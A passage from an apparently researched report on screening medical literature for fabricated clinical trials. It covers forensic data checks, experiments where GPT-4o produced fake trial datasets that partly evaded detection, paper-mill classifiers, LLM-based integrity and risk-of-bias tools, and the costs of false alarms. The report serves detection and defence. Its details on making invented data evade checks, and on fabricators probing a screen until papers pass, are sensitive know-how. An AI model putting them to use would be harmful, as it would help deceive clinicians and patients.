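Uneven last digits can also suggest fabrication. The last digit of a precise measurement should be spread fairly evenly from 0 to 9, but people who make up numbers favour some digits and avoid others. Nurses who round blood pressure to the nearest 5 or 10 also produce uneven last digits, so this check is weak by itself. Suspicious patterns sometimes appear even in a summary table. In one of the trials that Mol and colleagues examined, the numbers of women with ruptured membranes in the four groups were 20, 21, 22 and 23, and the numbers with threatened preterm labour were 16, 17, 18 and 19.

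Relationships between columns are probably the hardest thing for a person to invent by hand. Taller people weigh more on average, and patients with worse sight before an operation tend to have worse sight afterwards. If someone invents each column separately, every column may look normal while these relationships are missing. Men and women should also arrive at a clinic in an irregular order, so a runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of the same value, can detect rows whose order is too regular. Invented dates can fall on days when the clinic was closed.

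Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, combined such checks into a structured assessment. They found 120 existing checks, 48 of which needed individual participant data. The final tool has 31 items, 13 for published information and 18 for the dataset. According to *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a fertility meta-analysis that used the tool, the dataset items cover areas including unusual patterns, baseline characteristics, correlations, the pattern of allocation, inconsistencies within the data or with the publication, and general plausibility. A script runs some of the checks, and the assessor rates each item as having no, minor or major issues.

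Hunter and colleagues piloted the tool on 116 trials in newborn babies, 73 of which supplied data. It flagged at least one possible problem in 57 of the 73 (78%). Most of these problems were minor or honest errors that the investigators could resolve, and the team excluded only three trials. The problems in those three included major differences between the data and the publication, and a lack of association between variables that are normally related. An automatic rule rejecting every flagged dataset would have excluded 54 trials that the team kept.

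The team excluded nine (21%) of the 43 trials without data, for reasons such as problems with registration, ethics or plausibility, or failure to communicate. That is about five times the rate among the trials that shared data. Fabricators' reluctance to share may explain part of the gap, but the team also applied different checks to the two groups, and it counted failure to communicate against the trials that shared no data.

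The validation was small but well designed. A reviewer assessed 13 datasets in random order without knowing the authors, country or journal. Five came confidentially from journal editors who knew of problems, and eight came from publications or repositories and had no known problems. The reviewer rejected all five using the dataset checks alone and eventually accepted the other eight. Sensitivity and specificity were both 100%, but with so few datasets, the lower limits of the 95% confidence intervals were about 57% for sensitivity and 68% for specificity. Editors had already found problems in the five rejected datasets, so those problems may have been easier to detect than average. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that some of the eight accepted datasets could be untrustworthy too. A 2025 Cochrane methods report still listed validation of the tool as future work.

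The planned extension of INSPECT-SR for raw data has the working title INSPECT-IPD. A survey by Wilkinson and colleagues of 71 people experienced in assessing suspect studies suggests why developing it will take specialist help. Many did not recognise the statistical checks on the list, and eight said they did not know what a star plot was (a chart that shows several variables as the points of a star). Half of the 14 new checks respondents proposed were for raw data.

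An assistant will seldom have the dataset, so it is more realistic for journals or review groups to examine the data and for the assistant to record the outcome.

### Datasets made by language models

Hand-made datasets tend to contain copied rows and lack relationships between variables because inventing hundreds of patients is tedious, but language models remove that tedium. In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4, with a tool for running statistical code, to produce data for a trial that never took place. The data compared two eye operations and wrongly favoured one of them. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, a real trial of 77 people had found similar results with both operations up to two years after surgery. Giannaccare said they wanted to show how quickly a model could produce convincing results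 that contradict the evidence.

*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, who leads the INSPECT-SR project, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the dataset. According to the *Nature* report, as quoted in a post on Campfyre, the recorded sex of many participants did not match their first names. Vision measurements from before and after the operation were not correlated, nor were the before-and-after results of an eye-imaging test. The model had produced columns that were plausible individually but lacked the expected relationships between them, much as a careless human would. Wilkinson told *Nature* that such datasets were easy to make "at least superficially plausible", but this one failed a forensic check.

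A specialist quoted in Medical Technology worried that fabricators could correct any flaws a check revealed. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, the epidemiologist Matthias Wjst argued that producing a credible dataset was much harder than *Nature* had made it sound.

Wjst then joined the ophthalmologists for a direct test. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, produced data for three fictional eye studies in November 2024. Twelve datasets came from the standard GPT-4o model. The team examined these for signs of fabrication, then made 12 more with a customised version intended to avoid them, and repeated the examination:

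| | Standard GPT-4o | Customised version |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 | 12 |
| Tests that found a sign of fabrication | 103 of 304 (33.9%) | 14 of 304 (4.6%) |

The standard datasets had many of the same faults as the 2023 dataset. Names did not match the recorded sex, first visits fell on weekends, ages were inconsistent with dates, and variables that should have been related had correlations below 0.1. Last digits repeated too often in seven instances.

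Four of the 12 customised datasets passed every check as authentic. The team found suspiciously shaped distributions or other problems among the other eight, so the checks caught at most 67% of the datasets, with a confidence interval from about 39% to 86%. That figure may overstate how well the checks detect invented data. If all 304 checks were significance tests at the usual 5% level, genuine data would fail about 15, and the customised datasets failed 14. The published abstract does not mention any genuine datasets for comparison, so the checks' specificity is unknown.

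The experiment was a harder test of the checks than most real cases would be, because the people who made the data knew exactly which ones would be used. An examiner using tests they had not expected might have caught more, although a fabricator can also learn about such tests from the forensic literature.

Invented data can pass superficial checks. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025) describes 6,166 surgical cases that GPT-4o produced for research on legitimate uses of artificial data. No values were missing, every body mass index matched the height and weight, and the averages and ranges looked plausible to the researchers.

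The published summary figures still suggest that the patients are not real. Ages run from 18 to 89 with a mean of 53.5, heights from 150 to 199 cm with a mean of 174.5, and operations from 1 to 12 hours with a mean of about 6.5. Each mean is almost exactly at the middle of its range, as it would be if the model had spread the values evenly. Real patients cluster around typical values, and most operations are short. The patient with the highest body mass index, 66.2, has the minimum height and the maximum weight, and the patient with the lowest, 11.4, is almost two metres tall and weighs 45 kg. Software could detect both patterns from a table of means and ranges, without the individual patient records.

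*Evaluating a Large Language Model’s Ability* (2025), a case study of an artificial master's thesis, reached a similar result. It reports that ChatGPT's data seemed complex and consistent enough to be credible, but that a closer look would reveal unrealistic distributions in several variables.

All these datasets came from GPT-4, GPT-4o or OpenAI's o1, which much stronger models have since replaced. Current models write and run statistical code far more reliably, so faults such as weekend visits and miscalculated ages are probably rarer now. *Scientific slop*, an opinion paper from October 2026, argues that methods built to find copied material, impossible digits and overly clean data will struggle to detect AI-made data, and that forensic examiners will inevitably fail to keep up. It offers no new detection test, and its examples are mostly laboratory images and genomics. The argument about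 time is still persuasive, since inventing a dataset takes minutes, while Carlisle once spent more than 24 hours examining one.

Easily generated artificial datasets also weaken the other tests for new papers. GRIM and the baseline test work because fabricators used to make up the numbers in their tables by hand. If a fabricator has a model invent the patient data first and calculates the table from it, the table will contain no impossible averages, and its baseline differences may look like chance. These tests should still be useful for the many older papers that an assistant retrieves, and for catching honest errors in new ones, but a clean result on a trial from 2026 deserves less weight than the same result on a trial from 2010.

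Access to the raw data also becomes weaker evidence that a trial took place. A fabricator with a capable model could supply a dataset without the copied rows and early deaths that exposed the ivermectin trial. Examiners would have to compare it with records that the author did not create, such as the hospital's appointment system, the pharmacy's dispensing log, or the ethics committee's file.

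## Automated screeners: classifiers and language models that run the checks

People cannot assess an index of millions of papers at 45 minutes a trial, so most of the screening has to be automated. A classifier can learn from labelled examples to sort papers into suspect and sound, but it gives no reasons. A language model can work through a checklist such as INSPECT-SR and record an answer to each question. Researchers have tested classifiers on far more papers than language models, but no published study appears to have measured how many fabricated clinical trials either catches.

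### A classifier for paper-mill articles

Paper mills often reuse templates, changing the gene or the type of cancer but keeping the surrounding sentences. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise these templates. They took 2,202 cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted paper-mill products and added 2,202 control papers presumed genuine. They used 70% of the papers to train BERT, a small language model that needs little computing power, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. BERT scores each sentence of a title and abstract for its resemblance to paper-mill text, and the software averages the scores. The team chose a threshold to keep false alarms low.

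For a second test, the team used papers that image-integrity experts had listed as suspect:

| Test set | Paper-mill papers flagged | Control papers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch (551 papers) | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Image experts' lists (6,194 papers) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

Overall accuracy was 91% in the first test and 93% in the second. The team then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and the classifier flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Among the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022, so favouring prestigious journals gives an assistant limited protection.

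Some of the flags must be false alarms, and the classifier must also have missed some paper-mill papers. If the error rates from the first test held for the whole cancer literature, the true share of paper-mill papers would be

(9.87% − 4.4%) / (86.6% − 4.4%) = 6.7%,

where 4.4% is the false-alarm rate and 86.6% the sensitivity. The error rates from the second test give 10.4%.

The classifier needs only titles and abstracts, so it would suit assistants that lack the full text of many papers. However, the team left out clinical trials and literature reviews because it expected mills to use different templates for them. Assistants tend to rely most on these two types of paper, and screening them would require separate models.

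### Fabrication, or style, topic and country?

The control papers differed from the paper-mill papers in more than whether they were genuine. A third came from four leading journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*), a third from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 5% came from Chinese institutions, all of them in the same four journals. The paper-mill papers came largely from China and often dealt with topics such as microRNAs and lung cancer. A model could therefore score well by recognising routine Chinese papers on microRNA, whether or not their data were fabricated. The controls in the second test were again Nordic papers and papers from the four journals, so a developer can infer little from the 99% about how often the model would wrongly flag ordinary Chinese papers.

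The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 20% of those from Iran, but only 2% of those from the United States. Part of the difference is probably real, since other investigations have also traced many paper-mill papers to China. Scancar and colleagues argue that the classifier does more than detect Chinese writing, because 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47% of all papers in the two tests.

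That comparison is weaker than it looks. Half of the test papers were controls, few of which can have been Chinese, so about 90% of the paper-mill papers were probably Chinese. A classifier that missed the same share of paper-mill papers from every country would also have produced a figure of about 90%. Testing the classifier on verified papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals would give a much better answer, and the team suggests collecting more of these papers.

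The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported paper mills, so it raises few false alarms on papers from that period. But most of its training examples date from 2013 to 2023, and it may simply recognise the topics and phrasing of that decade.

Detecting fraud looks harder when the fraudulent and comparison papers are more closely matched. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) paired 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, and matched 98% of the pairs by topic. His best model, which used the words and two-word phrases in the full text, classified 75.6% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected 77% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. A model based on five signs of obscure writing, such as jargon and vague wording, classified only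 60.7% correctly.

Matching cannot explain the whole drop from 93%, because Markowitz also used simpler models and included many kinds of fraud, not just papers built from templates. He did not match papers by country, so the 75.6% accuracy may partly reflect national writing habits. The fraudulent papers had fewer adjectives, which he attributes to authors having no real events to describe, but writing in a second language might also reduce adjective use. Markowitz considers the accuracy too low for detecting new fraud.

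### Garbled phrases and suspicious citations

Some detectors search for known examples of what investigators call "tortured phrases". These can appear when a fabricator gets copied text past plagiarism software by running it through a program that replaces words with synonyms, which may turn "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". The method needs no training set, and a person can confirm each hit by reading the sentence, which makes a false accusation less likely than with a classifier.

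Fabricators can now avoid garbled phrases by asking a chatbot for a fluent paraphrase. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, review the available tools, including Geppetto, which the publisher Springer Nature developed to detect AI-generated nonsense. They list fluent, plausible text from current language models as the main weakness of tools that screen wording. Searches for garbled phrases should therefore be most useful on papers from before chatbots became common.

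Software can also check whether the short DNA sequences that laboratory papers often print match the genes named in those papers. Scancar and colleagues ran their classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier investigators had found wrong sequences or misidentified cell lines, and it flagged 72% of them without access to those findings. This suggests that the classifier detects something relevant to trustworthiness, but the result could still reflect the papers' country of origin, since some of the misidentified cell lines appear almost exclusively in Chinese papers.

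Reference lists can also raise suspicion. Paper mills often cite their own products, possibly because clients pay for citations, so a paper that cites many retracted paper-mill articles should be checked further. One such citation is weak evidence, because honest authors also cite papers that journals later retract. The audit of PubMed Central used a different detector, which looks for references to papers that do not exist. Both methods can help choose papers for further checks, but someone who invents a trial can easily give it a normal reference list.

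### A language model on INSPECT-SR

*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECT-AI, the closest thing to a test of a language model on a trustworthiness checklist. The team includes Jack Wilkinson and the three investigators of the 172 trials. INSPECT-AI covers four of the 21 checks in INSPECT-SR, which Cochrane formally endorsed in October 2025, according to Mo and colleagues.

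After a reviewer uploads a trial report, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the registration number and recruitment dates, along with their locations in the report. Ordinary software then looks up the paper and its authors in the Retraction Watch database and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and retrieves the trial's registry entry. The tool applies fixed rules to this evidence to suggest answers. For example, it suggests a concern if the registration date falls after the start of recruitment. The reviewer accepts or changes each suggestion and gives the overall verdict.

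This division of labour is sensible, because the language model only has to find facts in the text, and a reviewer can see exactly why the tool raised a concern. The team recorded 140 assessments of 95 papers, some by 13 volunteers and the rest by its own experts. Reviewers kept the tool's answer in 444 of 514 cases (86.4%). For papers that more than one person had assessed, the team also measured how often the reviewers agreed with each other:

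| Check | Reviewer kept the tool's answer | Reviewers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 118 of 129 (91%) | 15 of 18 papers |
| Expression of concern or similar notice | 122 of 127 (96%) | 16 of 19 papers |
| Notices on the team's other studies | 108 of 128 (84%) | 17 of 18 papers |
| Timing or absence of registration | 96 of 130 (74%) | 8 of 18 papers |

The 86.4% probably overstates how often the tool and an independent reviewer would agree, because the reviewers saw its suggestions before answering. Markovic and colleagues suspect that some reviewers accepted the tool's answer on retraction and skipped the check of the publisher's website that the instructions advised. The tool cannot open many of those sites, so it can miss a retraction that is neither in the Retraction Watch database nor marked on the uploaded PDF.

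The corrections show why automatic warnings based on authors' records are risky. In one case, the tool flagged a trial because an author shared a name with a computer engineer in the Retraction Watch database. In another, it counted a correction that only added a missing acknowledgement.

Registration caused the most disagreement and had often divided the RIA assessors too. Reviewers have to decide which dates matter and how much delay is acceptable. The overall verdicts also varied. Eight assessments of one paper ranged from no concerns to serious concerns.

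The cost of running the tool is no obstacle, since each additional paper cost less than 10 US cents to analyse and a million would cost under $100,000. Reviewing its suggestions would cost far more. The larger limitation is that none of the four checks examines the trial's results, where most evidence of invented data would be, and three of them look for notices that journals have already published. Markovic and colleagues did not test the tool on a set of known fabricated and genuine trials, so its sensitivity and specificity are unknown. They also cite an earlier case study in which Au and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to automate part of the TRACT checklist.

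There is little evidence that models can recognise untrustworthy papers without such a structure. When the models in Thelwall's experiment falsely described a sound article as retracted, mistakes in the article did not seem to be the reason.

### What risk-of-bias studies can add

Researchers have tested language models much more thoroughly on assessing risk of bias. The task is similar in that the model reads a trial report, answers structured questions and gives a verdict. Most studies use one of two Cochrane tools, RoB 1 or its more complex successor, RoB 2, and compare the model's ratings with published human ratings.

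*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) gave ChatGPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials. The other three studies used full reports. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 200 trials. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings of 50 trials from a masked panel of reviewers. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) was the smallest study, with 29 trials.

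| Study | Model | Tool | Agreement with human overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | RoB 1 | 51% (kappa 0.22) |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | RoB 1 | kappa 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | RoB 2 | kappa 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | RoB 2 | 46% (kappa 0.23) |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | RoB 2 | 79% and 86% in two runs |

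Lai and colleagues' percentages are higher partly because they merged "some concerns" with "high risk", which left only two possible answers. The models in the other studies agreed with people only slightly to fairly well. On RoB 2, the models tended to be harsher than people. ChatGPT-o3 rated 34% of Gandhi and colleagues' trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% in the original reviews. On RoB 1, ChatGPT-4o was more lenient than the human reviewers, rating 30 of Rose and colleagues' 75 trials as high risk when they had rated 53.

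Human disagreement limits how high these scores can go. Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2. The models were also inconsistent between attempts. ChatGPT-4o repeated its overall rating for 75% of the trials in Rose and colleagues' study. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested and probably extract facts more reliably, but disagreement among reviewers still limits their scores.

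Two findings probably apply to trustworthiness checks as well. In Lai and colleagues' study, the model and the reviewers disagreed 74 times, 55 times over judgement and only 19 times because they had taken different facts from the report. This supports using the model for extraction, as INSPECT-AI does. Nyrhi and colleagues found that all four models failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. A developer should therefore use ordinary software to fetch the registry entry rather than rely on the model.

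The agreement figures do not carry over to detecting fabrication, because risk-of-bias tools assume that the report is truthful. In Lai and colleagues' study, the model matched the Cochrane reviewers on 9 of 10 judgements about one of the 29 trials, better than its average, but the journal later retracted that trial. Neither the model nor the reviewers had been asked whether the trial could be trusted.

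### Why AI-written prose proves little

Most honest authors now use a language model, so a developer who tried to exclude papers that one wrote could also exclude honest work. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They tracked 379 words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often each would have appeared without ChatGPT.

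The word "these", for example, should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract written with AI help contained the word, the share of such abstracts would have to be at least

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

The share of AI-assisted abstracts would be higher if only some of them contained the word. Combining many words gives a tighter estimate: 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers by the end of 2025. Even for methods sections, the figure was 54%.

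A perfect detector of AI prose would therefore flag about nine in ten recent papers. It would flag authors working in a second language most often. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI assistance in 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% of papers from countries where most are. The detector would also pass every trial fabricated before late 2022, because people wrote those reports themselves.

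Real detectors have significant limits. The word-frequency method estimates what share of thousands of papers had AI help, but it cannot identify which ones. Holzwarth and colleagues cite studies that repeatedly found detectors for single documents inaccurate, but give no error rates for medical abstracts. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of preprints, found that its method's false-positive rate differed between reviews and other papers. It also notes that current methods cannot distinguish between types of AI use, such as correcting grammar and writing a whole paper.

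Classifiers trained to detect false content can end up detecting AI-written text instead. *MedFabric* (2026) examined software that separates fabricated answers to medical questions from correct ones. On an earlier dataset, where people had written the correct answers and a language model had written the fabricated ones, a classifier that used only writing style scored up to 88%. When a language model had written both, the same approach did no better than chance. These were short answers, not trial reports, but a classifier trained on old reports of genuine trials and new AI-written fakes could easily learn to rely on writing style too.

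A fair test has to remove such clues. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which tries to detect AI-fabricated tables of results, starts with 1,012 recent papers on language technology and generates fake papers in the same field and format. A similar collection of clinical trials would need genuine and invented reports matched by specialty, country, journal and amount of AI editing.

### When fabricators can test against the screen

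All the accuracy figures above come from papers whose authors were not trying to evade that particular screen. Once a screen is public, a fabricator can run a draft through it, change the wording and try again. Suppose that a classifier catches 87% of paper-mill abstracts, and that each rewritten version has an independent 13% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

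1 − 0.87ⁿ,

which is 50% for five versions and 94% for 20. Versions of the same abstract will tend to get similar scores, so random rewriting would work less well than this. But a fabricator can also learn which phrases raise the score and remove them, and a language model can produce the rewrites in minutes.

In the experiment with invented eye-study datasets, signs of fabrication became about seven times rarer after the researchers customised the model to avoid them. The share of cancer papers flagged stopped rising after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that new AI-written templates, successful action against paper mills and delays in listing recent papers may have contributed.

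Three journals are now trying out their classifier on submitted manuscripts. People make every final decision, and editors do not tell authors when the classifier flags a paper, so that paper mills cannot learn from the result. This secrecy would be harder to maintain in an assistant. If the assistant showed a warning beside suspect papers, or never cited them, a mill could find out which of its papers had passed by asking it questions. The mill would have to wait until after publication, which is slower than testing a draft, but it could then use the papers that passed as templates for the next batch.

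Secrecy also disadvantages honest authors, who cannot challenge a flag they do not know about. Mo and colleagues want screening systems to have explainable outputs and documented error rates. A developer could publish the error rates and let authors appeal while keeping the model and its threshold private, though each successful appeal would reveal something about how the screen works.

Fabricators have more difficulty evading screens for papers already in print, because they cannot rewrite those papers without a visible correction. A developer can rerun each improved classifier over the whole index and catch papers that an earlier version missed. For new papers, checks against outside records should stay effective longer than checks of wording, because a fabricator can use a chatbot to remove a suspicious phrase in seconds but cannot backdate a trial's entry in a public registry. A patient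 fabricator can still register an invented trial in advance, wait two years and then publish it, so the registry check mainly adds to the time and effort that fabrication takes.

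## What false alarms cost: the arithmetic and the measured effects of exclusion

Any screen that runs over a whole index will flag some genuine trials, and an assistant that hides them deprives clinicians of sound evidence.

### How many flags are right

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trials are fabricated and that a screen has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any existing screen.

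| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The screen classifies 895 of the 1,000 trials correctly, yet only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) are right. Genuine trials are so much more numerous that a tenth of them outnumber four-fifths of the fabricated ones. In general, for a prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c,

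positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

If 25% of trials were fabricated, about the top of the range estimated for published trials, 73% of flags would be right. At 5% prevalence, raising specificity to 99% would make 81% of flags right, while raising sensitivity to 100% would make only 34% right. When fabrication is rare, a developer who wants trustworthy flags should therefore work on specificity first.

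A second check can also help. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it will flag 32 of the 40 fabricated trials again and about 10 of the 95 genuine ones, so 77% of the remaining flags will be right. But the two checks together catch only 64% of all the fabricated trials. Mo and colleagues propose a similar sequence for systematic reviews, with low-effort automated checks first and INSPECT-SR mainly for the trials they flag. Real checks often share errors, though. For example, a small, honest team that registers its trial late may also report its methods badly and fail both checks.

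The chance of an error also grows with the number of studies an answer cites. If an assistant cites ten studies drawn independently from this literature, the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If it replaces every flagged study with one that passes, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 10/865)¹⁰, or 11%, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged trials are fabricated. But if all ten studies are genuine, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A specificity of 99% would reduce this to about 10%.

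Some research groups publish many fabricated trials on the same subject, so studies on one question are not really independent. Fewer than 40% of answers would then contain a fabricated study, but those that do might contain several.

### When to exclude a trial and when to warn

Whether a 30% chance of fabrication justifies excluding a trial depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p now stand for the probability that a particular trial is fabricated, H for the harm from using a fabricated trial, and L for the loss from dropping a genuine one. Keeping the trial has an expected cost of pH, and excluding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Exclusion is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

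p > L / (L + H).

If using a fabricated trial does three times as much harm as excluding a genuine one, the assistant should exclude any trial with more than a 25% chance of being fabricated, so it would exclude one with a 30% chance. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and the assistant should keep that trial. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if excluding a genuine trial is 19 times as harmful as using a fabricated one.

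Much of the argument about the burden of proof depends on this ratio. Journals usually retract a paper only after someone has shown that it is flawed. *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews* calls that bar "far too high" and argues that researchers should have to answer questions about their own trials. *Assessing the Integrity of Clinical Trials Included in Evidence Syntheses* (Núñez-Núñez, Cano-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023) recommends excluding studies with proven problems and analysing how much the merely suspect ones affect the result. A retraction damages the authors' careers, so a journal can reasonably demand more certainty before retracting a paper than an assistant needs to leave it out of one answer.

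The right ratio depends on the question. Omitting one of 20 trials that agree has little effect, but omitting the only trial of a treatment for a rare disease may leave the clinician with no trial evidence. Using a fabricated trial is also most dangerous when no other trial can contradict it.

A warning is a compromise between keeping a trial and excluding it. Suppose that a warning prevents a share a of the harm when the trial is fabricated, and causes a share b of the loss when it is genuine, because some readers will wrongly dismiss the trial. Adding a warning is better than showing the trial without one when

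p > bL / (bL + aH).

This threshold is lower than the one for exclusion whenever b is smaller than a, as it should be if readers can look at the evidence and sometimes overrule a mistaken warning. Excluding the trial is better than warning about it when

p > (1 − b)L / ((1 − b)L + (1 − a)H).

If, again for illustration, H is three times L and a warning prevents half of the harm while causing a fifth of the loss, the rules are as follows.

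| Probability of fabrication | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | Show the trial normally |
| 12% to 35% | Show it with a warning |
| Above 35% | Exclude it |

If the assistant could only show the trial normally or exclude it, it should exclude the trial, given the 30% chance of fabrication. With warnings as a third option, the trial would get a warning instead.

*Trustworthiness Criteria for Meta‐Analyses of Randomized Controlled Studies* lists 21 criteria that editors of obstetrics and gynaecology journals have adopted. A trial that fails an "absolute" criterion should be left out of a meta-analysis's main results, while a trial that fails only other criteria is marked as lower in quality. The editors chose the criteria by majority, without estimating probabilities or harms.

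### What exclusion did to COVID-19 reviews

Weibel and colleagues also measured how RIA, their checklist, affects real reviews. Their final classification of the 206 COVID-19 trials, which came from 23 reviews, was:

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| No concern | 57 (28%) |
| Awaiting more information | 79 (38%) |
| Excluded | 59 (29%) |
| Not randomised after all | 11 (5%) |

Weibel and colleagues excluded 51 of the 59 trials for late or missing registration and the other eight because journals had retracted them. They excluded none for implausible methods or results, although questions remained about the methods of 28 trials and the results of 28. They stress that missing registration is not evidence of false results. The 28% is therefore the share of trials that met their standards, and the share with genuine data is probably much higher.

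A developer who used such a checklist to filter out fabricated trials could also exclude many genuine ones. Suppose that 25% of the 195 randomised trials, or about 49, were fabricated and that RIA caught all of them. Of the 138 trials excluded or left waiting, about 89 (64%) would still be genuine.

The median number of trials per meta-analysis fell from seven to two when the team kept only the trials with no concerns. The team could rerun 20 meta-analyses, and its interpretation of the result changed in nine. Three of the nine had no trials left. In the development study for INSPECT-SR, excluding every doubtful trial similarly emptied 22% of meta-analyses. Four of the reruns, all with death as the outcome, show how varied the effects were:

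| Treatment | All trials: risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Trials with no concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin | 12 trials: 0.50 (0.28 to 0.88) | 1 trial: 0.33 (0.01 to 8.05) |
| Remdesivir | 8 trials: 0.92 (0.78 to 1.08) | 4 trials: 0.91 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| Interleukin-6 blockers | 16 trials: 0.88 (0.82 to 0.95) | 4 trials: 0.84 (0.78 to 0.91) |
| Corticosteroids | 9 trials: 0.89 (0.80 to 1.00) | 4 trials: 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) |

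Excluding trials changed the ivermectin result from an apparent halving of deaths to an estimate too imprecise to indicate benefit or harm. The remdesivir estimate hardly changed but became less precise, which was the more common pattern. Interleukin-6 blockers still showed a benefit after 12 of 16 trials were excluded.

The corticosteroid result counts among the nine changes because its risk ratio shifted by 0.01, which was enough to change its category. Weibel and colleagues treated a risk ratio below 0.90 as a potential benefit and anything from 0.90 to 1.11 as little or no effect. The confidence interval became narrower and no longer included 1. The nine changes out of 20 therefore include both serious losses of evidence and at least one borderline reclassification.

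Reviewers using the usual standards had rated similar shares of the failed and passing trials as having a high risk of bias (21.4% and 23.0%). Excluding the failed trials therefore removed many that looked methodologically sound, which loses valid evidence if their data were genuine.

The pregnancy and childbirth reviews offer a rough measure of false alarms, because the reviewers gave trial authors a chance to respond. Their screening tool initially failed 128 of 374 trials. Journals had already issued notices about three of these, so the reviewers tried to contact the researchers responsible for the other 125. Researchers supplied more information on 43 trials, and the reviewers cleared 35 of them. At least 27% of the initial flags (35 of 128) were therefore unnecessary by the reviewers' own standards. The true figure may be higher, since the reviewers also excluded 18 trials for which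 they could not find a contact address. The 81% clearance rate among trials with more information may not apply to the rest, because researchers with good answers are probably more likely to reply.

The reviewers eventually excluded 93 trials, which changed 6 of the 18 reviews in ways they considered clinically important, though it is unclear whether the new conclusions are closer to the truth. They had given trial authors at least three months to respond. An assistant that used the same tool without contacting the authors would have excluded all 128 trials.

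### Which researchers the false alarms affect

False alarms affect some researchers more than others. A team at a small hospital may have no one to handle registration or English-language paperwork, and its trial may lack details that a large university's research office would supply. Older trials are also at a disadvantage because many began before today's rules existed.

The Würzburg group behind RIA published separate analyses of registration and ethics approval for 188 of the COVID-19 trials. Pscheidl, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, found that investigators had registered 58% of the trials before enrolling anyone. Weber, Pscheidl and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of ethics approval as part of a research integrity assessment*, checked whether each trial had a recognised ethics committee, an approval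 number and participants' consent. Combining their counts for the 156 trials that took place within one country gives this comparison:

| Region | Trials | Registered in time | Passed the ethics check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 41 | 34 (83%) | 27 (66%) |
| South America | 26 | 13 (50%) | 16 (62%) |
| North America | 24 | 11 (46%) | 7 (29%) |
| Asia | 55 | 17 (31%) | 24 (44%) |
| Africa | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7 (70%) |

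The registration figures support the complaint about fairness. A rule requiring timely registration would exclude about 70% of the Asian and African trials but only 17% of the European ones. Trial size explains part of the gap, since 83% of trials with at least 200 participants were registered on time, compared with only 25% of those with fewer than 100. But even among national trials with several centres, 83% were registered on time in Europe and 41% in Asia.

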